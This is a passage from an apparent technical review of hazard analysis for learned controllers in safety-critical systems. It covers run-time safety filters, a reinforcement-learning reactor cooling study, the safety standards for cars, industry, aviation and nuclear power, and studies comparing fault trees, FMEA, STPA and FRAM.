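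Defining the region can be hard even when a safe state exists. Singletary and colleagues note that calculating the largest possible region becomes impractical for machines with many state variables and limited control power. Forecasting the fallback's path avoids this calculation, but it requires a good model of the machine, and the resulting region may be smaller than necessary.

The limits may also leave out mission requirements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that existing monitors mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres. They don't check whether the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A drone monitor that checked only for obstacles could permit collision-free detours until the battery was too low to reach a landing site.

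Overrides can themselves be dangerous. If the drone makes 1,000 approaches a day and the monitor needlessly stops it on 1% of them, it makes ten sudden stops a day, any of which could cause a collision if another drone is following closely. A policy that doesn't account for the monitor may also keep proposing the same forbidden command, making the machine jerk back and forth at the boundary. Gradual blending and latching reduce this jerking. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report delays, false alarms, safety margins, completed tasks and successful recoveries, because frequent needless stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

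Tight limits can also remove the reason for using a learned controller. Winther and Fredriksen concede that a monitor that checks each output will discard some commands that are better than any its designers thought of. They suggest that the monitor watch the system's state instead and intervene as late as possible.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal reply. It treats the filter as part of the environment in which the policy trains, and proves that a policy that is optimal in that environment, when run with the same filter, performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety limits. In the paper's simulated tasks, training caused no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of policies trained without a filter.

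The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which overrides a command only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe region. Real filters intervene earlier because their models and sensors are imperfect. Suppose the drone detects walls at 14 metres and its readings can be 0.2 seconds old. At 10 metres per second, the wall may really be 12 metres away, so the monitor has to brake as soon as the wall appears, and the learned controller has no time to steer around it. At 8 metres per second, braking and delays take up 9.5 metres, which leaves the controller about half a second to steer. A sensor with a longer range would allow the same at full speed, so improving the sensor can help more than improving the policy.

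### Learned control after a fault

Engineers can also reverse the arrangement and let a learned controller take over when ordinary control no longer works. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines this for a submarine whose reactor loses a coolant pump. The usual response is to shut the reactor down by dropping the control rods. This protects the reactor, but the loss of power can create safety problems for the submarine as a whole.

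The alternative is natural circulation, in which hot coolant rises and cooler coolant sinks, so that heat can leave the reactor without a pump. The flow is weaker and changes as the submarine tilts, and conventional controllers based on a model of normal operation don't fit it well. Montana and colleagues, from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, simulated a simplified cooling loop with two branches. Eight heaters, which the policy could switch on and off, represented the reactor's power. The policy received the tilt angle and recent temperatures, and this reward:

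$$r_t = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } T_t < T_{\text{limit}} \\ n_t - c & \text{if } T_t \ge T_{\text{limit}} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of heaters switched on, $T_t$ is the temperature and $c$ is a fixed penalty. The trained policy kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and tilts, and switched off more heaters when the researchers made a heat exchanger fail. They also trained a version on temperature readings with errors of up to 1 degree, with the errors chosen to make the best action as uncertain as possible. After an initial transient, this version kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 degrees, but not with larger ones.

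To see what the policy had learned, the researchers fitted a decision tree to 6,000 of its choices. The tree matched up to 97% of them using only the current temperatures of the two branches. It showed that the policy would switch on all the heaters if the branch temperatures were very different. The researchers consider this arguably harmless because the simulated physics never produces such a difference, but a fault that the simulator doesn't include might. They go too far in saying that the tree makes it possible to verify the policy, because a proof about the tree would not apply to the network, and the choices that the tree didn't match could lie close to the temperature limit.

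The study tested the policy without a monitor, and its reward penalizes overheating but weighs that penalty against power. The shutdown system could still act as the fallback. As an invented example, if the pump fails once in ten years and the learned controller mishandles one in ten of those failures, the reactor would need an emergency shutdown once in a hundred years instead of once in ten, and the crew would usually keep some power. The reactor's safety would still depend on the shutdown system. The team would have to show that a shutdown works even when it starts late, from the higher temperatures that a failing policy may cause.

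## Which analyses standards and regulators ask for

Before a company can put a learned controller into a car, an aircraft or a reactor, it usually has to follow a standard and show the results to a regulator or an independent assessor. Committees of engineers from industry, research and government write these standards. A team with a limited budget will start with the hazard analysis its standard names, so standards strongly influence which hazards teams look for.

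### Road vehicles: hazards with and without a fault

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles: Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. The development team rates each hazardous event on how severe the harm could be (0 to 3), how often the car is in that situation (0 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (0 to 3). A table in the standard converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D. If no rating is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. For a lower total, ordinary quality control is enough.

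Suppose a learned controller makes an unnecessary emergency stop. On a motorway, the stop could kill someone (severity 3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (exposure 4), and a driver close behind has little chance of stopping (controllability 3), so the event gets level D. The same stop in a car park might rate 1, 3 and 1, which is too low for any level.

At level D, the standard highly recommends working forwards from component failures, as FMEA does, and backwards from the hazard, as a fault tree does. Its other examples of suitable methods include event trees and HAZOP, in which a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "late" to each flow in a design. The level D target for random hardware failures is that together they should cause the event less than once in 100 million hours.

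These methods suit the brake's valves and computer. But a network with no fault might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a lorry and brake hard. ISO 26262 does not cover how well a system performs when it is working normally, so the team could follow it carefully and never check how the network responds to shadows.

The industry filled this gap with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), after a preliminary version in 2019. It covers hazards that come from a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification omits something or the system can't perform well enough in some conditions. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A circumstance that exposes the insufficiency, such as the bridge's shadow, is a triggering condition. In the delivery drone's collision, the manufacturer's specification was insufficient because it allowed 0.4 seconds for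 delays whatever the wind, and the tailwind was the triggering condition.

By adopting ISO 21448, the car industry accepted the main objection to relying on failure-chain analysis, which is that an accident can happen while every part works as its designers intended. It did not accept Hollnagel's view that such accidents arise from ordinary variation. ISO 21448 still describes a chain of events: a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency, the car behaves dangerously, and somebody fails to avoid the harm. The team looks for the insufficiency and then corrects it or restricts the function, much as it would with a fault. An annex adapts the fault tree into a "cause tree" for this purpose and also shows how to apply STPA to automated driving.

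This compromise works well for the shadow, which a team can reproduce and test. It works less well for the late warehouse cart, because the load, the delay and the age of the position report were each within tolerance. The team would have to notice the combination before it could record it as a triggering condition.

ISO 21448 accounts for situations that nobody has noticed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The team shrinks the known hazardous group by changing the design, and the unknown hazardous group by searching for such scenarios, for example with long test drives and randomly varied simulations. The team can use accident statistics to set a target for the amount of driving, but the limits on what failure-free testing can show apply here too.

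ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to components that use machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreeing on a full standard. The team derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, documents the component's data, tests and analyses the component, and builds an assurance argument that includes measures for after the sale. For the learned brake, the team therefore needs a conventional failure analysis of the hardware and a separate investigation of wrong outputs from a network with no fault.

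### Industrial control

The car industry adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the general standard for electronic safety systems in factories and process plants. IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high, and assigns each a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 allows an average failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level divides both limits by ten. Jahanian's safety valve, which is out of action with probability 0.0066, would fit SIL 2 on that figure alone, but the limit also has to cover failures of the sensor and logic that operate the valve.

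These numbers apply to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 treats software errors as systematic, as Pai does for neural networks, so the team does not calculate a rate for them. Instead, the team has to use development techniques from a set of tables, which include fault trees and event trees and make stricter recommendations at higher SILs. Most of the techniques assume a traceable design, which trained weights lack. The tables also rate the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, though a team can still use AI this way if it justifies the choice.

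ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it offers guidance without setting requirements. It first classifies AI technology by whether existing standards are adequate for it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under those standards. Class II covers AI for which the standards are not enough but additional methods can make up the difference, and Class III covers AI for which no known methods can do so. A large policy that turns camera images into commands would probably belong in Class III for any demanding safety function.

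The report then considers what the AI does. At the most demanding usage level, it makes automatic decisions inside the safety function. At level C it is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D engineers have separated the two well enough to prevent this. Winther and Fredriksen's learned controller, which runs beside a plant's independent safety system, would be at level C or D, depending on whether its mistakes make the safety system act more often. An engineer can therefore make the problem much easier by moving the learned controller out of the safety function, without learning anything new about the network. ISO and IEC have since begun work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification with actual requirements.

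### Aviation: functional hazards and a limit on severity

Aviation safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong result in each phase of flight, and rate the severity of the effect. A catastrophic effect requires development assurance level A, a hazardous one B, a major one C and a minor one D. Developers have to produce more evidence for higher levels.

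This method starts from a list of functions, as FRAM does, but it examines how each function could fail instead of how its output normally varies. It records failures regardless of their cause, so "wrong bank command near the ground" is listed whether it results from a broken wire or poor training. The causes are analysed later, using the fault trees and similar analyses in ARP4761A, the industry's standard for safety assessment.

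Developers have trouble producing evidence for a neural network. One reason is the loss of traceability that the FAA describes. Another, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, is that test coverage becomes meaningless. Testers of critical software have to show that their tests exercised the whole program, but every neuron in a neural network plays some part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

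In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot that brought in about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

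The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. Developers still have to carry out the functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the document for components above level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue and plans a report on the gaps for June 2027. Aviation therefore has no finished industry standard for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

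The limit at level C is less restrictive for a design with a run-time monitor. When two independent components together prevent a catastrophe, ARP4754A, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, allows one to have level A and the other a level as low as C. In principle, a simple monitor could be developed to level A and the learned controller to level C. Their independence is hard to show if they share a sensor or perception software. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the European regulator won't accept a lower level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

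The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error. These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets a stated error rate. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs could then be correct, but the safety of the aircraft would depend on which inputs those are, and the surrounding safety assessment has to address that.

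### What the aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing guidance ahead of most applications. It published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them, in March 2024 and proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026, paper for a conference of aviation authorities). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and operations where there may be no person present, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026, announcement).

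The agency is also turning this guidance into rules, partly because of the EU's AI Act. It published a first proposal in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, the agency accepts only supervised learning that is complete before deployment, and no learned components at level A or B. Applicants must provide evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, which the agency calls learning assurance. One objective is to set a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Such limits normally hold only if the new data come from the same mix of situations,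 so they have the same weakness as the drone's test results when the manufacturer moved from the inland town to the coast. The agency also requires data that represent the intended operating conditions, which addresses this weakness as far as the developers know those conditions.

The FAA, by contrast, learns from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. It chose this function because a bad recommendation has minor consequences and the pilot makes the decision, which put the function at level D. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could meet its rules. This is a useful precedent for documentation, but the network advises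 the pilot and doesn't control the aircraft.

The EU relies mainly on each sector's own legislation for AI in cars and aircraft, so the AI Act's requirements will matter more in other sectors. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI in safety components of regulated products until 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, so the duties would probably apply to an autonomous infusion pump.

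### Nuclear power and the advice to use several models

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges a plant against general safety principles and lets the operator choose the methods. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a review written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, concluded that these principles were strong but that the accompanying guidance needed interpretation for machine learning. Adelard has since written a longer study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (final version, 4 March 2026), which is a contractor's advice, not a rule.

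British nuclear operators justify computer-based systems by showing that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and by having independent assessors examine the finished system. The consultancy Adelard sees difficulties with both for AI, because good practice is still changing and independent testing shows little about inputs between the test cases. It considers it infeasible in most cases to justify a system that keeps learning in use, because the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe. Bragg and Habli were much more optimistic and hoped to update the safety case during operation.

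Adelard accepts that a trained model's failures are systematic in principle, but considers it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can precisely describe the inputs that cause them. Many of the methods for random failures need a traceable link from component failures to system failures, which AI models lack. Adelard adds that a model is more likely to behave unexpectedly when other components have failed, because training data rarely cover such conditions. In the drone's fault tree, a drifting sensor could therefore also raise the controller's error rate, so the analyst can't treat sensor drift and controller errors as independent.

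The consultancy also warns against treating a model's own confidence value as a probability or using it in any reliability calculation. This warning supports the doubts about the similarity scores that Shorthill and colleagues tried to convert into a reliability figure.

Adelard's main advice on hazard analysis is to start with the whole system, including its operators and procedures, before examining the AI component. The analysis has four phases: defining the system's boundary, modelling the system, looking for hazards, and planning how to keep the analysis up to date. Adelard suggests modelling the system from several viewpoints because each can reveal different problems. The table applies these viewpoints to an invented example, a learned controller that sets the valves of a cooling circuit while an operator supervises.

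| Viewpoint | What it might reveal in the example |
|---|---|
| System architecture | The controller and the alarm use the same temperature sensor |
| Control relationships, as in STAMP, the theory behind STPA | The controller receives no confirmation that a valve has moved |
| Human factors and task analysis | The operator has to notice a slow drift during a shift change |
| Supply chain | The supplier retrains the model on data from a different plant |
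| Roles | Nobody has the job of deciding when to switch the controller off |

The analysts then apply guidewords to each model, as in HAZOP. Adelard wants researchers to compile new guidewords from known "pathologies" of AI, such as data drift, in which the inputs gradually become less like the training data. It distinguishes a pathology from its symptoms because some pathologies have no visible symptoms. For example, a wrong but plausible valve setting would look normal to the operator.

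The list of viewpoints includes STAMP but not FRAM. The models listed are typical ones, so an operator could add a FRAM model and still follow the advice. Adelard also recommends checking that the analysis covers the system as people actually use it, "not just the idealised engineered or software system". This is close to Hollnagel's distinction between work as done and work as imagined, and a team could reasonably use FRAM for the check.

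The operator first has to show that the AI is worth using. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard doubts that a learned controller could meet this test if it offers a small improvement on some inputs but brings significant new hazards. Montana and colleagues' controller for a reactor that has lost a pump would have a better case, since it does something that conventional controllers do poorly and leaves the shutdown system in place.

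### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The autonomy working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network for engineers who work on such systems, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022). The objectives apply to any industry and set out what a team should be able to demonstrate, without prescribing a development process or a form of safety argument.

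The working group sorts the objectives into three levels. The computation level covers the trained model, its software and its hardware, and its main aim is to prevent faults. At the architecture level, the aim is to tolerate faults, for example by checking the sensors or a planned route. At the level of the platform, such as a whole vehicle, the team defines what the system should and shouldn't do, including what behaviour is acceptably safe. For each objective, the team provides evidence or explains why its application needs only superficial treatment.

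The 2022 edition includes specific information on reinforcement learning, which required a change to one objective. The previous edition referred to inputs that differ from the "training, test and verification data", which assumes that developers have collected such data. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own experience. The objective now reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". For the simulated Crazyflie, operational inputs would be compared with the winds and trees it met in simulation. The evidence from Senczyszyn and colleagues would not meet this objective for strong wind, because the drone often failed in it.

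The working group acknowledges that the objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them. The objectives give a team a good list of questions but little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

### Where FRAM could be used

The table shows the methods that these documents name and suggests where a FRAM model could contribute.

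| Document | Methods it names | Possible use of a FRAM model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | FMEA, fault trees, event trees, HAZOP | Judging whether drivers and bystanders could avoid the harm |
| ISO 21448 | Cause trees, STPA | Finding combinations of conditions to test |
| IEC 61508 | Fault trees, event trees | Finding everyday practices that make the safety function act more often |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (slides on the draft) | Functional hazard assessment | Studying the crew's work, which the first issue leaves out |
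| Adelard's advice to ONR | STAMP, HAZOP guidewords, task analysis | Adding a viewpoint on how people actually use the system |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club objectives | No prescribed method | Supplying evidence for the objectives that concern people |

None of these lists includes FRAM or another success-modelling method. A team in any of these sectors may add a FRAM analysis, but it would not replace the analysis its standard calls for. STPA has a clearer route to acceptance because ISO 21448 demonstrates it and Adelard recommends the theory behind it.

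The omission is most noticeable for the people around the controller, the subject FRAM handles best. The aviation committee left human factors out of its first issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on them as a draft, also due at the end of 2026. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It does not specify a method, so an applicant could answer with a FRAM model based on interviews and observation.

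Under most of these documents, however, a FRAM finding counts as evidence only if a team turns it into something they can test. The warehouse's developers could write "heavy cart, late departure and old position report" as a triggering condition in the style of ISO 21448, set a maximum stopping distance of 2.4 metres, and run the cart in those conditions. An assessor could then check the result without accepting, or even knowing about, the theory of functional resonance.

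## Studies that compare the methods directly

Standards determine which analysis a team has to do, but they don't show which one would find the most hazards. To find that out, researchers have applied different methods to the same system and compared the results. The systems studied were a propane feed, train doors, car brakes, an aircraft collision warning and nuclear safety equipment. None of the studies describes its system as having a learned component, so the results apply to learned controllers only by analogy.

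### Three methods on one propane feed

In *Understanding industrial safety*, Smith, Veitch and colleagues (2017) applied a fault tree, a Bayesian network and FRAM to a system that controls a propane supply. An automatic system measures the pressure and adjusts a valve, and if it fails, a worker should take over with a manual valve. The tree and its numbers came from an earlier study that one of the researchers had co-written. The automatic system fails if any of its five parts fails, and manual control fails if the worker makes an error or the manual valve breaks. Each of these events has a probability between 0.14 and 0.34, so the automatic system fails with probability 0.733 and manual control with probability 0.371. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.272 that the propane feed is improperly controlled.

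The Bayesian network gave 0.115 for nearly the same equipment. It includes an alarm that can sound correctly, sound wrongly or stay silent, and it doesn't use strict AND and OR logic to connect the alarm to the worker's error. The choice of model changed the result by a factor of more than two.

FRAM gave no probability, but describing what each function needs led the researchers to ask how the worker would learn that the automatic system had failed. If the warning comes from the automatic system's own pressure sensor, one sensor failure disables both. They therefore added a second sensor that feeds the alarm and shows the worker the pressure. They entered this redesign in the older models and reported that the probability of improper control fell from 0.272 to 0.142 in the fault tree and from 0.115 to 0.104 in the Bayesian network.

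The fault tree figures don't support such a large improvement. The next table recalculates them from the published inputs.

| What the fault tree assumes | Probability of improper control |
|---|---|
| Original tree, in which nothing is shared | 0.272 |
| One sensor serves both the automatic system and the worker | 0.376 |
| Redesign as published: the worker errs only if the alarm and the second sensor both fail | 0.129 (reported as 0.142) |
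| Separate second sensor, and the worker errs as often as in the original tree | 0.348 |

The published comparison starts from a tree without the shared sensor, so its "before" figure leaves out the problem the redesign is meant to solve. With the shared sensor included, that figure is 0.376. The "after" figure is also too favourable. It replaces the worker's 27% chance of error with the roughly 4% chance that two devices fail together, so in the model a worker with a working alarm never makes a mistake. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the worker might err for other reasons and say that modelling this would take additional trees.

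If the worker's error rate stays at its original value, and the worker is unaware of the problem when the second sensor fails, the redesign lowers the probability only from 0.376 to 0.348. The gain is small because the new sensor is as unreliable as the old one. When some other part of the automatic system fails, a worker with a separate sensor lacks a reading in about one case in six, whereas a worker with a shared sensor always has one.

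As with the drone's shared sensor, a fault tree gives the right answer once somebody has noticed the link. FRAM's contribution may have been to help analysts notice it, but even the evidence for that is thin. The study's description of the system doesn't specify which signal alerts the worker, so the link was an assumption. An FMEA would probably have raised the same question.

The study also did not test what is distinctive about FRAM. The only variation it followed was the complete failure of a sensor, which is an ordinary basic event in a fault tree. The researchers went no further because the plant was hypothetical and had no workers to consult, and they considered it impractical to guess how its everyday work would vary. The FRAM discussion did raise questions that were hidden under "human error" in the fault tree, such as whether the worker is present, or too busy with other tasks to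 watch the pressure. In the version of the paper in his thesis, Smith calls the FRAM analysis only partially completed and recommends using FRAM together with the other two methods.

### A classroom experiment with fault trees, FMEA and STPA

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a proper experiment. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart at random into three groups of seven. Sixteen were master's students, mostly in computing and electronics, and few had any background in safety analysis. The groups analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Each group used each method once and saw each system once:

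| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision warning | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This arrangement is fair to the methods because a strong group helps all three equally. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find.

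Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored each list of requirements for recall and coverage. Recall is the number of requirements on the list divided by the number that all the methods combined produced. Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those that deal with a missing input or a wrong output.

| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Mean coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
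| Mean time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Every pair of methods showed a statistically significant difference in recall. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

STPA's lead over fault trees is large and held across three different groups and systems, but what it measures is less clear. The three recall figures add up to 100%, so either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the score is each method's share of everything the students wrote, so a longer list scores higher whether or not its entries are correct or important.

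The STPA groups produced 36% more than the FMEA groups in total but only about 10% more per minute of work, so part of the difference comes from the extra time they spent. The time limit may also have held the STPA groups back, since they used nearly all of their 120 minutes. A professional team would have weeks, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would then grow or close.

The measure of coverage may also favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using a list of control flaws from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA. A method that prompts its users to think about missing feedback will do well when "missing feedback" is one of the categories. The statistics should also be treated with caution, because there were only three lists per method. In addition, the methods' shares for each system add up to a fixed total, so a higher share for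 one method leaves less for the others.

The task also put fault trees at a disadvantage, because they work out how known failures combine, and participants had to write software requirements from a description of a system. The scoring gave no credit for minimal cut sets or probabilities, which are the main reasons to draw a fault tree. The experiment is good evidence that beginners given two hours write more requirements with STPA, but weak evidence about a safety team's other work.

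### One collision-avoidance system and two analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system, whose software warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher applied STPA first. A second, who had not looked at those results, then applied FMEA using the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and by their own rough estimate they needed about the same time.

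The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Both lists consisted largely of software errors and component failures. Sulaman and colleagues had expected the methods to find different kinds of hazard, since STPA's developers argue that older methods miss software errors and bad interactions between components. Interactions between components made up 18% of the hazards that only the STPA found and none of those that only the FMEA found. The STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for late or missing signals. The FMEA gave each hazard a priority, calculated by multiplying ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The researchers concluded that the two methods give similar results and complement each other.

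The researchers miscounted the hazards that both methods found. They report 13 shared hazards, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. But two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 FMEA entries match only 11 STPA entries. The correct figures are 11 shared, 11 found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA, which still add up to the 30 distinct hazards they report. STPA therefore found 22 of the 30 and FMEA found 19.

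The way Sulaman and colleagues match hazards between the two lists is doubtful, and the clearest example is the one most relevant to learned components. The STPA list includes a malfunction caused by incorrect input from object detection, and the FMEA list includes object detection by a faulty radar and camera. Sulaman and colleagues count these as two different hazards, each missed by the other method, but most engineers would call them the same hazard. They also count the FMEA's failure to activate the automatic brake and the STPA's missing brake signal as separate hazards. With looser matching, the two lists would look much more alike.

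The study also used a different analyst for each method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The STPA analyst was a researcher with about five years' experience, and the FMEA analyst had spent 20 years in industry. Only the FMEA list includes an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors. This could equally be because of the method or because the FMEA analyst thinks about security.

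Sulaman and colleagues point out that previous comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA were done by people involved in developing STPA. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the STPA found every cause in the official fault tree analysis and more. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, it produced 19 safety requirements that the official documents lacked. These are real additions, but a second analysis usually finds something the first missed, whichever method comes second. A fair test would also have a fault tree team try to add to a completed STPA.

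STPA has also done better than functional hazard assessment, the usual starting point in aviation. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is preferable for systems with several interacting parts and a lot of software.

### Blind trials on nuclear equipment

In a blind trial, analysts examine a system without being told about a flaw it is known to have. This is a much firmer standard for comparing methods than the number of problems each one lists, because the flaw is real.

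Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, describes one such test on a system that pumps cooling water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The system uses a turbine driven by steam from the reactor, and a controller adjusts a valve to give the required flow. In a real event, the turbine ran too fast although no component had failed. The STPA identified that a command to open the valve further would be dangerous when the turbine was already going too fast. One possible cause it listed was a late signal to switch on the controller, which could happen if a switch on the steam valve was set too high. Thomas's graph of the event shows that the switch-on signal came some time after the system had started.

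A learned controller with working hardware could cause the same kind of accident. However, the slide lists about a dozen other possible causes for that one command, including a broken sensor and a corrupted signal, and a long enough list will contain the true cause of almost any event. To judge the result, a safety team would need to know how many scenarios the analysis produced and whether the analysts thought this one important enough to fix.

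The larger trial, described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021), took place at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Thomas taught STPA to 59 of the regulator's staff, from summer interns to people with more than 20 years' experience. In one seminar, participants worked alone on a description of a real control system. In later workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight analysed two more systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in all the systems, and those flaws had led to real events. Thomas told the participants about them only after they had handed in their work, and reports that every group found real flaws.

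Newcomers did this within a short course, which is impressive, but the trial had no group using another method. It compared the newcomers only with the original design teams, and Thomas had chosen systems on which those teams had failed. Suppose that fault trees and STPA each catch 80% of flaws, independently. A trial limited to flaws that fault trees had missed would show STPA catching 80% and fault trees none, even though the two methods were equally good. A second group working through the same exercises with fault trees or FMEA would have provided the missing comparison with little extra work.

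The participants may also have guessed that there was a flaw to find, because the seminars had opened with case studies of modern accidents and an exercise set by a teacher usually has an answer. Design teams in industry have no such hint, and most of the systems they examine don't contain a flaw that has already caused an event.

The NRC staff were cautiously positive about STPA. They saw it as a complement to the probabilistic studies on which the agency relies, which seldom model software in any detail. Before accepting a licence application that rested on STPA, they said they would need criteria for judging the quality of an analysis and the competence of the analysts, as well as evidence that the finished system met the requirements the analysis had produced.

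The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods for digital control systems and similarly concluded that no single method was sufficient, according to an NRC record of its presentation. Its four main methods were event trees, two kinds of FMEA and STPA. Clark (2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories responded to that finding by building a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

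### Whether two teams would find the same hazards

None of these studies measured how much the lists differ between teams using the same method on the same system. If they differ a lot, an apparent difference between two methods may come only from the teams that used them.

In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the FMEA and the STPA of the collision-avoidance system agreed on 11 of 30 hazards, or 37%. Nobody can interpret this result without knowing how much two FMEA teams would agree, and that figure is missing. If each team found 20 hazards and they shared 12, they would agree on 12 of 28, or 43%, and changing the method would have mattered little more than changing the team. If two FMEA teams normally agreed on 90%, the 37% would show that the methods find very different hazards.

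The Stuttgart experiment can't show whether different groups get the same results with the same method, because only one group applied each method to each system. In the NRC workshops, several groups analysed the same systems with the same method, and Thomas observed that teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results. He doesn't report how consistent the results were or how he judged consistency. A later NRC exercise had two teams, but only one did the analysis while the other watched and learned (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*).

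That exercise does show one way in which teams could come to disagree. The team met weekly for five months to analyze a digital system that shuts down a reactor, using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. The documents were extensive but did not explain well enough why operators had to take certain steps. In one cell of the table of unsafe control actions, an analyst wrote that there was "presumably" a point where the operator pauses to make checks, but that the reasons for the checks had not yet been found. Another team would probably have guessed differently. A learned controller would leave many more such gaps, since no document explains why its weights do what they do.

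*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) reviews the literature on three methods and marks two of them, FMEA and functional hazard analysis, as dependent on the analyst's subjective judgement. The third, which simulates how a fault spreads through a model of the system, is not marked this way. Two teams running the same model would get the same answer, although they might well build different models. The Munich researchers who tested their FRAM model on drivers knew of no formal test of whether different analysts using FRAM reach the same results.

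A safety team can get a rough estimate of how much two analyses overlap by giving the same documents to two groups working separately, then asking a third person to match their lists without knowing which group wrote which. The team needs to write down the matching rules first, because the result can depend heavily on them, as the two object-detection entries in the collision-avoidance study show.

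### What safety experts choose

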